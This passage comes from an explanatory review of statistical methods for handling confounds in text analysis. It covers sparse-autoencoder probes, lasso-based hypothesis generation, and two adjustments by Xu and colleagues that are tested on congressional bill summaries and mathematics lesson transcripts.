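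Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to remove spurious features automatically. For three tasks on which the probes did badly with unfamiliar texts, they asked a language model to rank the top eight features by relevance and kept only the highest-ranked. Keeping just one feature raised the score by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, but they concluded the third task needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses on unfamiliar texts, so spurious features were probably not the main cause. Overall, probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary ones and often did worse when the type of text changed.

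### Adjusting the choice of features

Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find out how groups of texts differ. Movva and colleagues proposed a widely used method in 2025, in which a sparse autoencoder turns each text into features, a lasso selects the features that best predict the label, and a language model describes each selected feature in a sentence. These sentences are easier to read than a list of words but no less open to confounding.

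In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) give an example from earlier research on political speech. Language about national parks predicted a speaker's party because some states have much more public land than others, although the topic is not inherently partisan.

Two proposed methods adjust for recorded confounds when selecting features. The first adds the confound to the lasso, along with its interaction with every feature. The second divides the texts into groups by the confound and subtracts each group's averages from its feature and label values. This removes differences between groups, as residualising does. It then gives texts in small groups more weight so that large groups do not dominate.

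In the invented collection where women wrote 70% of the diaries and 30% of the commentaries, a feature that is more often active in diaries predicts gender, even if it is active equally often in women's and men's texts within each genre. Subtracting each genre's average from the labels and the feature gives each woman's diary a label of 0.3 and each man's a label of −0.7, while the feature averages zero for both groups. The feature also averages zero for both groups in the commentaries, so selecting it would not improve the lasso's fit.

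Xu and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of bills from the US Congress, arranged so that the correct differences were known. In one test, the differences of interest concerned topics that were rare in one of the two collections. In the other, the differences reversed between an earlier and a later period. The table shows how similar the differences described by each method were to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

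| Method | Rare topics | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lasso | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Lasso with interactions | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Subtracting averages and reweighting | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Language model shown sample texts and the confound | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Language model shown examples of each correct difference | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Each method worked in the situation it was designed for and failed in the other. Adding interactions greatly increases the number of features, and the data contain few examples of each when a topic is rare. Subtracting averages does not stop differences in opposite directions from canceling out. A researcher who does not know which situation applies should compare the groups separately. Telling a language model about the confound did not help.

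The researchers also tried the second method on real data, using transcripts of mathematics lessons. They looked for differences between teachers who were better and worse at helping students with errors, adjusting for how much of the lesson was spent managing behaviour. The ordinary lasso picked out management language and instructions about tasks such as collecting items. The adjusted version picked out teachers asking students to explain concepts to one another, which seems closer to good teaching. Across this dataset and one of congressional speeches, experts rated the descriptions found only by the adjusted method as more helpful than those found only by the ordinary lasso (3.1 against 2.5 out of 5). But there were only five such descriptions per method, and two experts rated each dataset.

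The adjusted method also picked out extended discussion of units of weight. This may reflect the lesson's topic more than the teacher's skill, and the researchers had not adjusted for topic. Xu and colleagues note that their methods cannot identify which confounds matter or correct for any that a researcher leaves out.

Text may contain evidence of a confound that nobody has recorded. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) examines whether sparse-autoencoder features can stand in for such confounds. These features could help adjust for genre and topic, but some may be mediators, such as one that detects insomnia in a study of depression.
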